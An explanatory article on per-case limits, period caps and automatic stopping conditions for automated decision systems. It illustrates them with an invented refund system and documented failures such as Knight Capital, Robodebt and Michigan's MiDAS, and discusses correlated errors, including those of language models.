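# Limits and automatic stops for automated decisions

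## What a limit on automated decisions is

A limit on automated decisions is a restriction, built into software in advance, on what an automated system may do before a person has to step in. Such limits appear in share trading, card payments, public benefits, data centres, medical pumps and, more recently, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves). They are used because a faulty system tends to repeat its fault in every similar case, at machine speed. In 2012, an order router at the US broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost over $460 million, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2013).

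A limit restricts how much damage an automated system can do when it is wrong. It doesn't make the system more accurate, and it sometimes holds up decisions that were right.

### Automated decisions and cases

An *automated decision* is one that takes effect without a person first approving that particular case. A *case* is one decision together with its effect, such as a payment, a refusal, an order to buy shares or a command to a machine. Writing the rule beforehand or reviewing a sample of results afterwards does not count as approving a case.

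UK data-protection law makes nearly the same distinction. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when no human played a meaningful part in making it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that meaningful involvement requires a reviewer to come in before the decision applies to anyone and to have the authority to change it. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

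The legal category is narrower in two respects, however. Its safeguards cover only significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect, which a £40 refund usually won't have. The ICO also leaves out systems that merely apply a simple rule a human has already set, such as a list of the payment cards a business accepts. Neither exclusion makes sense when the aim is to contain damage, because ten thousand small wrong refunds add up to a large sum, and a simple rule with a typing error can misdirect as many payments as a complicated model can.

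### The refund system

Protections are easier to compare when the system they protect stays the same. Take, then, an invented online retailer whose software reads each refund claim, decides it and pays the money with no clerk involved. The idea is not far-fetched: OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a refund agent among its examples of agents that can serve as tools for other agents. The retailer's system runs day and night at a steady rate, and its normal figures are these:

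| Quantity | Normal value |
|---|---|
| Refunds approved | 500 an hour, or 12,000 a day |
| Average refund | £40 |
| Standard deviation of refunds | £60 |
| Money paid out | £20,000 an hour, or £480,000 a day |
| Claims refused | 25 an hour, or 600 a day |
| Smallest tenth of refunds | £6 or less, averaging £4 |
| Share of refunds under £600 | 99.9% |
| Refunds one clerk would approve | 60 a day |
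| Clerks the system replaces | 200 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the amounts spread around their average. Here it is larger than the average, which happens when there are many small refunds and a few very large ones. Both the small and the large refunds matter for setting limits. Each hour, 50 refunds are for £6 or less, and together they come to only about £200 of the £20,000. About 12 refunds a day are for £600 or more, and these are legitimate, such as a refund for a returned washing machine.

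A clerk who misread the refund policy would get at most 60 approvals wrong in a day. The same error in the software would affect the work of 200 clerks, including those on the night shift.

### What each protection does to one faulty payment

Suppose that the retailer owes a customer £40 and that the system, through some fault, issues a refund of £4,000.

A *per-case limit* is the largest value or effect the system may give a single case without human approval. If the retailer has set it at £600, the software holds the £4,000 payment and passes the claim to a clerk. The retailer loses nothing on this case, the customer waits a little longer, and the system moves on to the next claim. The limit's weakness is that it applies to each case separately, so a thousand wrong payments of £599 would all go through.

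The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires this kind of limit for firms that trade by algorithm. They must set maximum order values that keep uncommonly large orders out of the market. A firm may still submit a blocked order that turns out to be legitimate, but only exceptionally and for that specific trade, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. A per-case limit always needs some such route, because otherwise legitimate cases, like that of the customer with the washing machine, would stay blocked.

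A *period cap* is the largest total value, or the largest number of cases, allowed in a set period. Suppose the retailer has no per-case limit but caps refunds at £25,000 an hour, and the system has paid £10,000 so far this hour. The £4,000 refund fits under the cap, so the system pays it. If the fault persists and the next refunds are also for £4,000, the system pays two more, bringing the total to £22,000. The software then holds the next refund and any later one that would push the total past £25,000, whether it is correct or not. When the new hour begins, the total returns to zero and the faulty payments resume.

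The US rule on market access, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires both kinds of protection. Brokers must reject orders that exceed appropriate price or size parameters, either order by order or over a short period. They must also reject orders that would breach a total credit or capital threshold, set for each customer and for the broker itself. These thresholds differ in *scope*, which is what a limit adds up over. The retailer's cap of £25,000 an hour would give very different protection if it applied to each customer rather than to the whole business.

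A period cap also depends on how quickly the software counts. The EU regulation requires trading firms to include every order in the calculation immediately. Customers who rent computing services from Google can set a monthly spending cap. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that when estimated costs pass the cap, Google pauses new use of the service until the next month begins. But the cost figures arrive with a delay, requests already under way run to completion, and the customer pays for any overrun, so Google advises setting the cap slightly below the true maximum. If a customer lifts the cap by hand, it will not trigger again that month unless they raise the amount.

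A *stop* is a halt that lasts until someone authorised restarts the system, and a *stopping condition* is the measurable event that triggers it. For example, the condition might be three refunds above £600 within ten minutes. One such refund every two hours is normal, so three in ten minutes would be a strong sign of trouble. The faulty £4,000 payment still goes out, because one large refund is not enough to show a fault. If two more like it follow within ten minutes, the third meets the condition, and the system pays nobody until an authorised person restarts it, even if a new hour begins. The EU regulation requires this type of stop for trading firms. After a set number of repeated executions of a strategy, the system must switch itself off "until re-enabled by a designated staff member".

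A stop therefore differs from a cap in how it ends, though the two are easy to confuse. For UK contactless cards, the law firm Linklaters gives the limits as £100 for a single payment and, across several payments, either £300 in total or five consecutive payments. The £100 is a per-case limit. The £300 is a small stop, though it resembles a period cap. Once the cardholder reaches it, the terminal requires a PIN, and the total does not reset at midnight. The stop's scope is one card, and its authorised person is the cardholder. The sums may change, since according to the banking trade body UK Finance the UK's financial regulator has allowed firms with strong fraud controls to amend their limits since 19 March 2026, though most customers will see no immediate difference.

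### Tests, alerts and off switches

When asked how they limit an automated system, organisations often point to other safeguards, most commonly accuracy testing before launch, alerts to staff and a manual off switch. Each is worth having, but none restricts what the system does when nobody is watching.

Testing estimates how often a system is wrong on the cases the testers thought to try, under the conditions of the test. Suppose the retailer runs the refund software on 10,000 old claims and finds 99% of its approvals correct. A month later an engineer changes a file so that amounts arrive in pence, while the payment program still reads them as pounds. The software approves the same claims as before, so it is still 99% accurate by the test's measure, but it now pays every customer a hundred times too much. The EU trading regulation requires firms to test algorithms in an environment separate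 from the live one and then, before deployment, to set limits on the price, value and number of orders, even for algorithms that have passed.

An alert notifies a person that something may be wrong but leaves the system running. The EU regulation requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event, but the response then depends on staff, who are to take remedial action "as soon as possible". In the refund system, payments continue at 500 an hour while the alert sits in someone's inbox. A customer creating a Google Cloud budget chooses between "Alerts only" and enforcement of the cap. Both options send emails as spending rises, but only enforcement blocks anything.

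A manual off switch is the control most similar to an automatic stop, because it can halt a system just as completely. Trading firms must have one, called kill functionality, which lets them immediately cancel any or all orders that have not yet executed. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, explains that "a single decision of the investment firm" should be enough to withdraw them. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act also calls for the people overseeing a high-risk AI system to be able to interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

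Under both laws, someone has to decide to press the button. That person must be awake and believe that the fault is real. If halting loses the business sales, they must also be willing to take the blame for a false alarm. With a stopping condition, people decide in advance when the system should halt, while they have time to think. The switch is still useful for faults that the conditions don't cover, but it can't reverse what has already happened. Cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo a completed trade, and halting the refund system does not recover the £4,000.

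### Four faults

Four faults will serve to test the protections. They differ in where the error lies and in who bears the loss.

In the *hundredfold error*, every amount goes out multiplied by 100, so a £40 refund becomes £4,000. A similar error occurred in June 2025 at Norsk Tipping, Norway's state lottery company. Guy and Pettersson (2025) reported that its software multiplied prize amounts by 100 when it should have divided them, making the figures 10,000 times too large. The South China Morning Post put the number of players who received wrong prize messages at 47,000. According to Norsk Tipping's *Vi er lei oss over å ha skuffet så mange* (2025), the company paid none of the wrong prizes, so the error affected only the messages. The invented retailer has no gap between telling customers an amount and paying it.

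*The double payment.* The system pays every refund twice. Each payment has the right amount and goes to the right person, so the only error is the duplication. On Christmas Day 2021, the British arm of the bank Santander made 75,000 duplicate payments worth £130 million because of a scheduling problem (Harty, 2021, *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day*). The average was about £1,700, an unremarkable sum for payments from businesses to their staff and suppliers. The bank then had to work with the recipients' own banks to get the money back.

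The system wrongly refuses one valid claim in ten. A refusal is an *adverse decision*, one that takes something from the person concerned. Here, customers bear the loss and the retailer spends less. For significant decisions, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires organisations to let people contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. That remedy helps people who notice and complain, but only in their own cases, and it doesn't change the rule that caused the refusal.

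In a *slow drift*, the share of approvals that are wrong creeps up from the usual 1%, or 5 an hour, to 5%, or 25 an hour. The retailer accepts the usual 1% as a cost of doing business. Perhaps the share rises because fraudsters have gradually learned which photographs of broken goods the software accepts. The size and number of refunds look ordinary, and the system doesn't break at any particular moment.

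The question is which faults each protection bounds, and how many correct decisions it holds back. Bounding a fault means putting a ceiling, known in advance, on the harm it can do. How well a limit works depends on the number it sets. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, in which the US brokerage industry's own regulator describes failings at its member firms, includes unreasonable aggregate daily limits among them. A cap of £10 million an hour on the refund system would meet the definition of a period cap but would hardly ever hold back a wrong payment. A cap of £19,000 an hour would constantly hold back refunds, and in most hours of normal running the retailer would owe nearly all of them.

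## Why human errors scatter and machine errors repeat

A team of clerks and a computer program can make the same number of mistakes in a year but pose very different risks, because the clerks' mistakes arrive a few at a time while the program's may arrive all at once. Statisticians describe this difference with *correlation*, which here measures how much errors tend to occur together. A correlation of 0 means that a decision is no more or less likely to be wrong when another one is, and a correlation of 1 means that either every decision is wrong or none is.

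### The same average with a different spread

Suppose an organisation makes N decisions, each with a probability p of being wrong. If a wrong decision scores 1 and a right one scores 0, each score has an average of p and a variance (the standard deviation squared) of p(1−p). The number of errors is the sum of the scores, so its average is Np, whether or not the errors are correlated.

The variance of a sum has two parts. One adds up the variances of the N separate decisions, which gives Np(1−p). The other adds a term for every pair of decisions, because errors that occur together push the total further from its average. Counting each pair in both orders, there are N(N−1) such terms. If any two errors have the correlation ρ, each term is ρp(1−p). Adding the two parts gives:

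Variance of the error count = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

The refund system approves 12,000 refunds a day, and normally 1% of them are wrong, an average of 120 errors a day. If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the variance is 118.8 and the standard deviation is about 11, so almost every day will have between 87 and 153 errors. If the errors are fully correlated (ρ = 1), the variance is 12,000 times larger and the standard deviation rises to about 1,194. The average is still 120, but 99 days in 100 have no errors, and on the remaining day all 12,000 refunds are wrong.

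At £40 a refund, both versions cost the retailer an average of £4,800 a day. The retailer can budget for that as a running cost if the errors are independent, but if they are fully correlated, it loses nothing for months and then £480,000 in a day.

Real systems fall somewhere in between, and it takes very little correlation to change the picture:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Average errors a day | Standard deviation |
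|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 120 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 378 |
| 1 | 120 | 1,194 |

Nobody could detect a correlation of 0.01 by comparing a handful of decisions. But the formula multiplies it by 11,999, which makes the standard deviation as large as the average. A pilot with a few hundred cases can therefore look steady but be a poor guide to what happens at full volume.

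The same formula shows what the retailer lost when it replaced its 200 clerks. Suppose each clerk has a 1% chance each day of misreading the refund policy and getting all 60 of that day's approvals wrong. The errors are fully correlated within one clerk's work but independent between clerks. The average is again 120 errors a day, and the standard deviation is about 84. Ten clerks would have to misread the policy on the same day for 600 refunds to be wrong, which would happen about once in 25,000 days. This unplanned protection came from dividing the work among people who make their mistakes separately, and it disappears when one program does all the work, even if the program is no less accurate.

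### Common-cause failure

Engineers who design power stations and aircraft install spare components so that one failure won't matter, but a single event can disable both a component and its spare. For example, a flood can reach both pumps, or a technician can miscalibrate both sensors with the same faulty instrument. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. The equivalent for automated decisions is a *common-cause error*, in which one fault in a rule, model or input causes wrong decisions in many cases at once.

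The beta-factor model is a simple way to calculate the effect. It splits a component's failures into those that happen independently and those that take out all the similar components together. The factor β (beta) is the share that comes from the common cause. If Q is the probability that one component fails when needed, the probability that two both fail is approximately:

[(1−β)Q]² + βQ

If two pumps each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If β, the share of failures that come from a common cause, is 10%, they fail together about once in 925. A third pump barely helps, because the common cause disables it too, and all three still fail together about once in 1,000 attempts. Engineers would gain far more by reducing β, for instance by putting the pumps in different buildings, than by buying a fourth pump.

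The same reasoning applies to checks on decisions. The retailer could require a second program to agree before any refund goes out. But if both programs read the amounts from the same faulty file, the second will confirm the first one's mistake every time.

The model is crude. It assumes that a common cause disables every component, and engineers have to estimate β from past failures, which new software doesn't have. It is most useful as a warning against multiplying small failure probabilities when the failures share causes.

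### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme used annual figures from the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system spread a person's annual pay evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the government asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly. If they couldn't, it demanded money back.

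The wrong rule was that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the 13 fortnights of the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each fortnight of the year, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income 13 times.

Staff had used averaging for years, but only as a last resort, according to *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the Acting Ombudsman, explains that earlier data matching had produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff had investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. If the person under investigation couldn't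 supply their income figures, officers could get them from the employer.

In 2009–10, those checks cleared the person in about a quarter of the discrepancies, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from a Senate committee's inquiry into the scheme. The new system dropped the officer's check and left people to find their own payslips or bank statements, in some cases from as far back as 2010. If they didn't, the system defaulted to the average, which had been a rare fallback before automation.

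It also removed the limit that staff time had placed on volume. The committee found that the department went from 20,000 interventions a year to between 10,000 and 20,000 a week, or 26 to 52 times as many. Glenn reports that the department estimated 783,000 interventions for 2016–17.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021). In 2020, the government counted 470,000 debts based wholly or partly on averaging, the website Austaxpolicy reported.

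These figures show how widely the rule was applied, and the number of people who owed nothing may be smaller. A debt based on averaging alone had no proper legal basis, whatever the person earned, but the amount was wrong mainly for people whose earnings varied. Glenn notes that averaging favoured some of them, but others were charged far too much. He describes Ms C, a student with several casual jobs, who received a demand for A$4,386.09. When staff reassessed her case by hand, the debt fell to A$507.55. By then she had lost her job, which she blamed on the stress.

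The scheme also received scrutiny. The department paused it in January 2017 after public criticism. That April, Glenn's report found the debts accurate on the information available to the department when it made each decision, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. But the finding on accuracy also shows why checking an automated system's calculations isn't enough. The system could calculate correctly in every case and still be wrong, because the calculation relied on a faulty assumption.

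### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency made a similar mistake. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, identified suspected benefit fraud and imposed penalties, in many cases without a staff member making the decision.

The agency later reviewed all 62,784 fraud findings from the period that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the outcome for two groups:

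| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 reversed accusations. Some sources also cite a higher figure, 93%, from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, which the local broadcaster FOX 17 covered in *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016).

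One rule accounts for many of the wrongful fraud findings. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly across the weeks. A person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March therefore seemed to have been working while claiming. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of 6,872 reversals, or about 4,950 cases, to this practice. That count comes from partway through the review and covers only cases with some staff involvement, so it can't be extended to findings the computer made alone.

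The Talent Investment Agency describes a broader error, in which the system in effect treated an overpayment as proof of dishonesty. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to defraud anyone. Comparing records can reveal an overpayment but usually not intent, so a rule that infers intent from an overpayment will fail in the same way for every honest person who fills in a form wrongly.

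Individual appeals did little to stop it. People won or lost 4,955 cases on appeal, about 7% of all the fraud findings.

### People share errors too

The MiDAS figures also complicate the contrast between people and machines. Investigators handled the second group of cases, and the agency still had to reverse 44% of their findings. That is about half the rate for the computer alone, but the referred cases may have differed from the start, so the gap doesn't measure how much the investigators helped. Most of the reversals counted in that group came from averaging, which the staff had evidently accepted or applied themselves.

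People who work from the same manual make the same mistakes. If the retailer's training course told all 200 clerks that customers have 30 days to return goods, when the policy gives them 60, the clerks would refuse valid claims as uniformly as a program would.

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, distinguishes two kinds of error. *Bias* is the average error, the amount by which judgements miss in the same direction. *Noise* is the scatter of judgements that ought to be identical, measured as a standard deviation. The average squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, so in a single case a given amount of noise does as much harm as the same amount of bias.

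Over many cases, shared errors come to outweigh independent ones, whether people or machines make them. Suppose clerks set refunds 50p too high on average, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of £5. In a single refund, the typical random error is ten times the bias. Over 12,000 refunds, the bias adds up to £6,000 because it always runs in the same direction, while the random errors largely cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of about £550.

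Noise still does harm. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein regard it as a serious fault in courts, hospitals and insurance companies, because two people with the same case deserve the same answer. A customer who loses £5 is no better off because another customer gained it. An organisation that automates to remove noise is removing a real injustice, but it is also removing some of the variation that kept errors from repeating.

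Even people following a bad manual have some chance of noticing that something is wrong. A clerk who has refused ten angry customers in a morning may ask whether the rule is right. One member of the compliance staff told a union that the Robodebt system went live without their team seeing it, and that the team could have pointed out many problems. The union, which had an interest in defending its members' jobs, passed this on to the Senate committee. The claim is still plausible, because compliance staff used to ring employers and hear that someone had worked for only three months. But when staff do notice a problem, the people in charge may not listen.

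The contrast is therefore one of degree. The more people follow the same instruction instead of forming their own judgements, the more their errors repeat rather than scatter, like those of a conventional program, which follows its instruction every time.

### Whether language models scatter

The errors of language models, the programs behind most AI agents, fall somewhere between the human and machine patterns. These models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may seem as inconsistent as a person, approving a refund claim on one run and refusing the identical claim on the next.

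Randomness in a model's output offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose a doctored photograph of a broken kettle fools the model on 70% of runs. If 1,000 fraudsters send in the photograph, about 700 get paid. The randomness has reduced the loss, but the 700 errors still have one cause, and more will follow until someone removes it. If a refused fraudster can submit the claim again, the chance of being paid within two attempts is 91%.

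Having a second model from a different company check the first helps the retailer only when the two fail on different cases. Recent research suggests that they often fail on the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong, using 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On a question with four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. Two closely related Llama models from Meta matched 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer matched 99.87% of the time, though they have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models were also more alike in their errors, so an organisation that picks the two best models available may get two that make the same mistakes.

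When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on about 99.6% of questions.

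The rate at which two models' wrong answers match is a slightly different measure from the ρ in the formula, though. When the only choices are to pay or refuse, each claim has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always match. The important measure for the retailer is how often they are wrong about the same claims.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and correlated the errors of each pair. The correlations ranged from 0.742 to 0.822 and averaged 0.771. The average was 0.781 on a subset of 414 questions, excluding those whose answers might have leaked into the models' training data. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

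If three forecasters have equally large errors, averaging their forecasts leaves (1+2ρ)/3 of the error variance of a single forecast, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.771, about 85% remains, so two extra models remove only 15%. At 0.2, in the middle of the human range, two extra people remove 53%.

The comparison has three weaknesses. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation comes from the questions. The human range comes from separate research that used different questions. None of these papers measured refund decisions. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that a second model is an independent check. To find out, the retailer would have to test both models on the same claims and count how often both are wrong on the same one.

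### When a repeated error is easier to undo

Repetition can also make errors easier to find and fix. *The Evolution of Automation at Google* points out that a shared platform "centralizes mistakes", so once engineers fix a bug in the code, it stays fixed everywhere. People doing the same task by hand each do it a little differently, so no single fix corrects them all. If 200 clerks have 200 different misunderstandings, the retailer has to find each one, whereas if one program pays every refund twice, a single search of the payment records will list all the duplicates.

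Robodebt partly supports this. By the time of the class-action settlement, the government had refunded A$707.9 million of the A$751 million it had recovered. A refund that large is hard to imagine if thousands of officials had each misjudged cases in their own way.

Even so, the search was much harder than it should have been. Manthorpe found that the agency had not recorded which debts relied on averaging, so it had to identify them manually. The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts on averages alone, but it didn't announce refunds until May 2020. To reverse decisions in bulk, an agency needs a log of the rule, the rule's version and the inputs used in every case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, which would give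 them a chance to find a shared fault.

A log doesn't help if the effect can't be reversed. Google describes a case in which automated software treated any machine with an unused first disk as empty. Engineers had deliberately left that disk unused across a large storage cluster, and the software wiped the whole cluster. Google recovered only because it kept several live copies of the data elsewhere. Money is easier to restore than data that has no copy, if whoever has the money can be made to return it. The retailer can pay a wrongly refused customer later, but it can only ask the recipients of duplicate refunds to send the money back.

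Repaying people often doesn't make up for all the harm done to them. Objectors to the Robodebt settlement told the Federal Court of financial hardship, anxiety and shame at being branded welfare cheats. One mother said her son had taken his own life after a demand for a debt she says he did not owe. In that settlement, the government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of the refunds. A court approved a further A$548.5 million in June 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended. The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion.

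The affected people also become harder to reach over time. In a separate case, people had overpaid debts to Centrelink, Australia's welfare service. SBS News' *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds. Some died without knowing* reported that only 338 of the 44,000 people potentially owed refunds had received them. About 2,700 had died before the agency identified the problem.

The argument that errors are easy to reverse is therefore strongest for faults like the double payment, which leave an obvious mark on every case they affect. It is weakest for the slow drift, where bad approvals look just like good ones in the records and there is no faulty line of code to search for. To find them, the retailer would have to redo the work it bought the software to avoid and examine the claims one at a time.

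## How much harm builds up before a person can act

When an automated system develops a fault, the damage depends on how fast the system works, how often it is wrong, what each mistake costs and how long it keeps running. *Exposure* is the harm that can build up between the start of the fault and the moment the system stops:

Exposure = cases per hour × harm per wrong case × share wrong × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

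The times are in hours. Time to notice runs from the first wrong case until a person realises that something may be wrong. Time to decide covers finding out what is happening and judging whether it justifies a halt. Time to halt runs from that decision until the last wrong case, counting any payments already in the queue.

Suppose the hundredfold error affects the refund system, and staff take 30 minutes to notice, 10 to decide and 5 to halt it. Every refund is wrong, and paying £4,000 instead of £40 costs the retailer an extra £3,960. The exposure is 500 × £3,960 × 100% × 0.75, or about £1.5 million. Of that, £165,000 builds up in the five minutes between the decision to stop the system and the halt.

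### Slow faults and fast ones

The four faults do harm at very different speeds:

| Fault | Wrong cases an hour | Harm per wrong case | Harm an hour | Time to reach £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold error | 500 | £3,960 | £1,980,000 | 30 minutes |
| Double payment | 500 | £40 | £20,000 | 2 days |
| Wrongful refusals | 50 | £40 | £2,000 | 3 weeks |
| Slow drift | 20 | £40 | £800 | 7 weeks |

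For the refusals, the table counts only the money withheld from customers. For the drift, it counts the wrong approvals above the usual five an hour, once the drift has reached its full size.

The hundredfold error does nearly 2,500 times as much harm in an hour as the drift, but it is much easier to notice because the retailer's bank balance falls by £2 million an hour. The drift might continue until an annual audit. A full year of it would cost £7 million, as much as three and a half hours of the hundredfold error. Robodebt's harm also built up slowly, with unlawful claims averaging about A$46,000 an hour for more than four years.

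The formula assumes that the fault starts at full strength and stays there. A fault that grows steadily from nothing to full strength over the same period does half as much harm. With some faults, each wrong case makes the next one more expensive. The formula also leaves out harm that continues after the halt, such as the cost of recovering the money.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost over $460 million in one morning.

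Knight's order router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent those to exchanges. A router like this has to count the shares it has already traded, or it will keep sending child orders after the parent order is filled. An old function called Power Peg included such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the count to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg, which then had no working way to stop.

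In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes/no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. The same flag would now start the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

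The first signs of the problem came before any money was at risk. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 automated emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't review them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

Before the market opened, Knight had also received 212 parent orders for the start of trading. Power Peg processed them and, once trading began, sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, the router's orders led to 4 million executions, or completed trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight now held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had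 sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy.

No single trade looked alarming. The average trade was about 100 shares and eventually lost about $115. The formula multiplies that loss by 5.3 million trades an hour, all of them wrong, and by three-quarters of an hour. The trades also moved the market, and in 37 of the stocks the price shifted by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The SEC later imposed a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with the loss.

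### Where the 45 minutes went

Senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of positions building up in an internal account, the 33 Account, almost as soon as the market opened. Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and trying to do it.

Knight's staff were looking at a tool called PMON, which showed positions only after trades had taken place. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's financial exposure, so it relied entirely on people to monitor it. It also didn't display account limits, so staff had to know a limit already to see that Knight had exceeded it. When volumes were high, which was when Knight most needed the tool, PMON fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

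Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. Its technology team searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the most recent change is a common and usually sensible response to a software fault, but here it made the problem worse because Power Peg then handled the flagged orders on all eight servers.

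Knight's team was trying to diagnose the fault before halting the system, and each minute of diagnosis cost an average of about $10 million. Diagnosing first makes sense when a halt would cost much more than the fault. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

### The limit that nobody enforced

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the 33 Account's gross position, which counts shares held and shares owed together. But it had not linked the account to any control that could block orders, so the router kept trading after the account passed the limit.

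An enforced $2 million limit might have stopped Knight's trading after roughly one second. The account's gross positions reached $6.65 billion ($3.5 billion plus $3.15 billion) in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second if they grew evenly. If losses had been proportional to positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000 by the time it passed the limit. If the halt had taken another ten seconds, the loss would have been nearer $2 million.

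This is an average, and the positions probably didn't build up evenly, especially since the attempted fix made the problem worse partway through. The account may also have held other positions at the start. But even at a hundredth of the average rate, the account would have passed its limit in under a minute and a half.

One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies, which stopped trading when they exceeded a set limit on profit and loss. In October 2011, another part of the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million by generating quotes from leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but, according to the SEC, didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC found that Knight had broken the US market access rule.

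### Why a watcher is not a stopping condition

Knight had people watching, and they saw the fault early. One could conclude that it needed better people or a better screen. The argument against relying on any watcher, however good, has four premises:

1. While a fault lasts, the harm grows with every minute that the system runs.
2. A person needs some minimum time to notice, decide and act.
3. People watch less well when faults are rare.
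4. People often override warnings, including correct ones.

Therefore, a person watching an automated system can't keep the harm below a ceiling known in advance.

Even an excellent watcher takes time to react, and harm can build up during that time. Attention also lapses and people override warnings, so nobody can say how long the slowest response will take or put an upper limit on the loss. Having someone watch a screen can still reduce the average loss, sometimes by a great deal, but it doesn't allow the retailer to promise its bank that a fault will cost no more than £50,000.

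For most repeated decisions, such as payments, refusals and trades, harm grows with delay almost by definition. One exception is when Google's software wiped an entire storage cluster. The damage came from a command that nobody could undo, and a quick halt is little use against a fault like that.

Even a quick human response can allow large losses. Suppose Knight's staff had needed only one minute to notice the fault, one to decide what to do and one to halt the router. At the average rate, the firm would still have lost about $31 million. An alert within five seconds, as the EU's trading regulation requires, would have cut the loss only to about $21 million, because staff would still have needed two minutes to understand the alert and respond.

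### Attention when faults are rare

In 1943, the British authorities asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known test, people watched a clock hand that moved in equal steps and reported whenever it made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour.

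Researchers call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of work on it. Mackworth found that he could reduce or remove the decline by giving people a half-hour break, interrupting them with a telephone call or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to pay special attention, as an employer might after a missed fault, had no effect.

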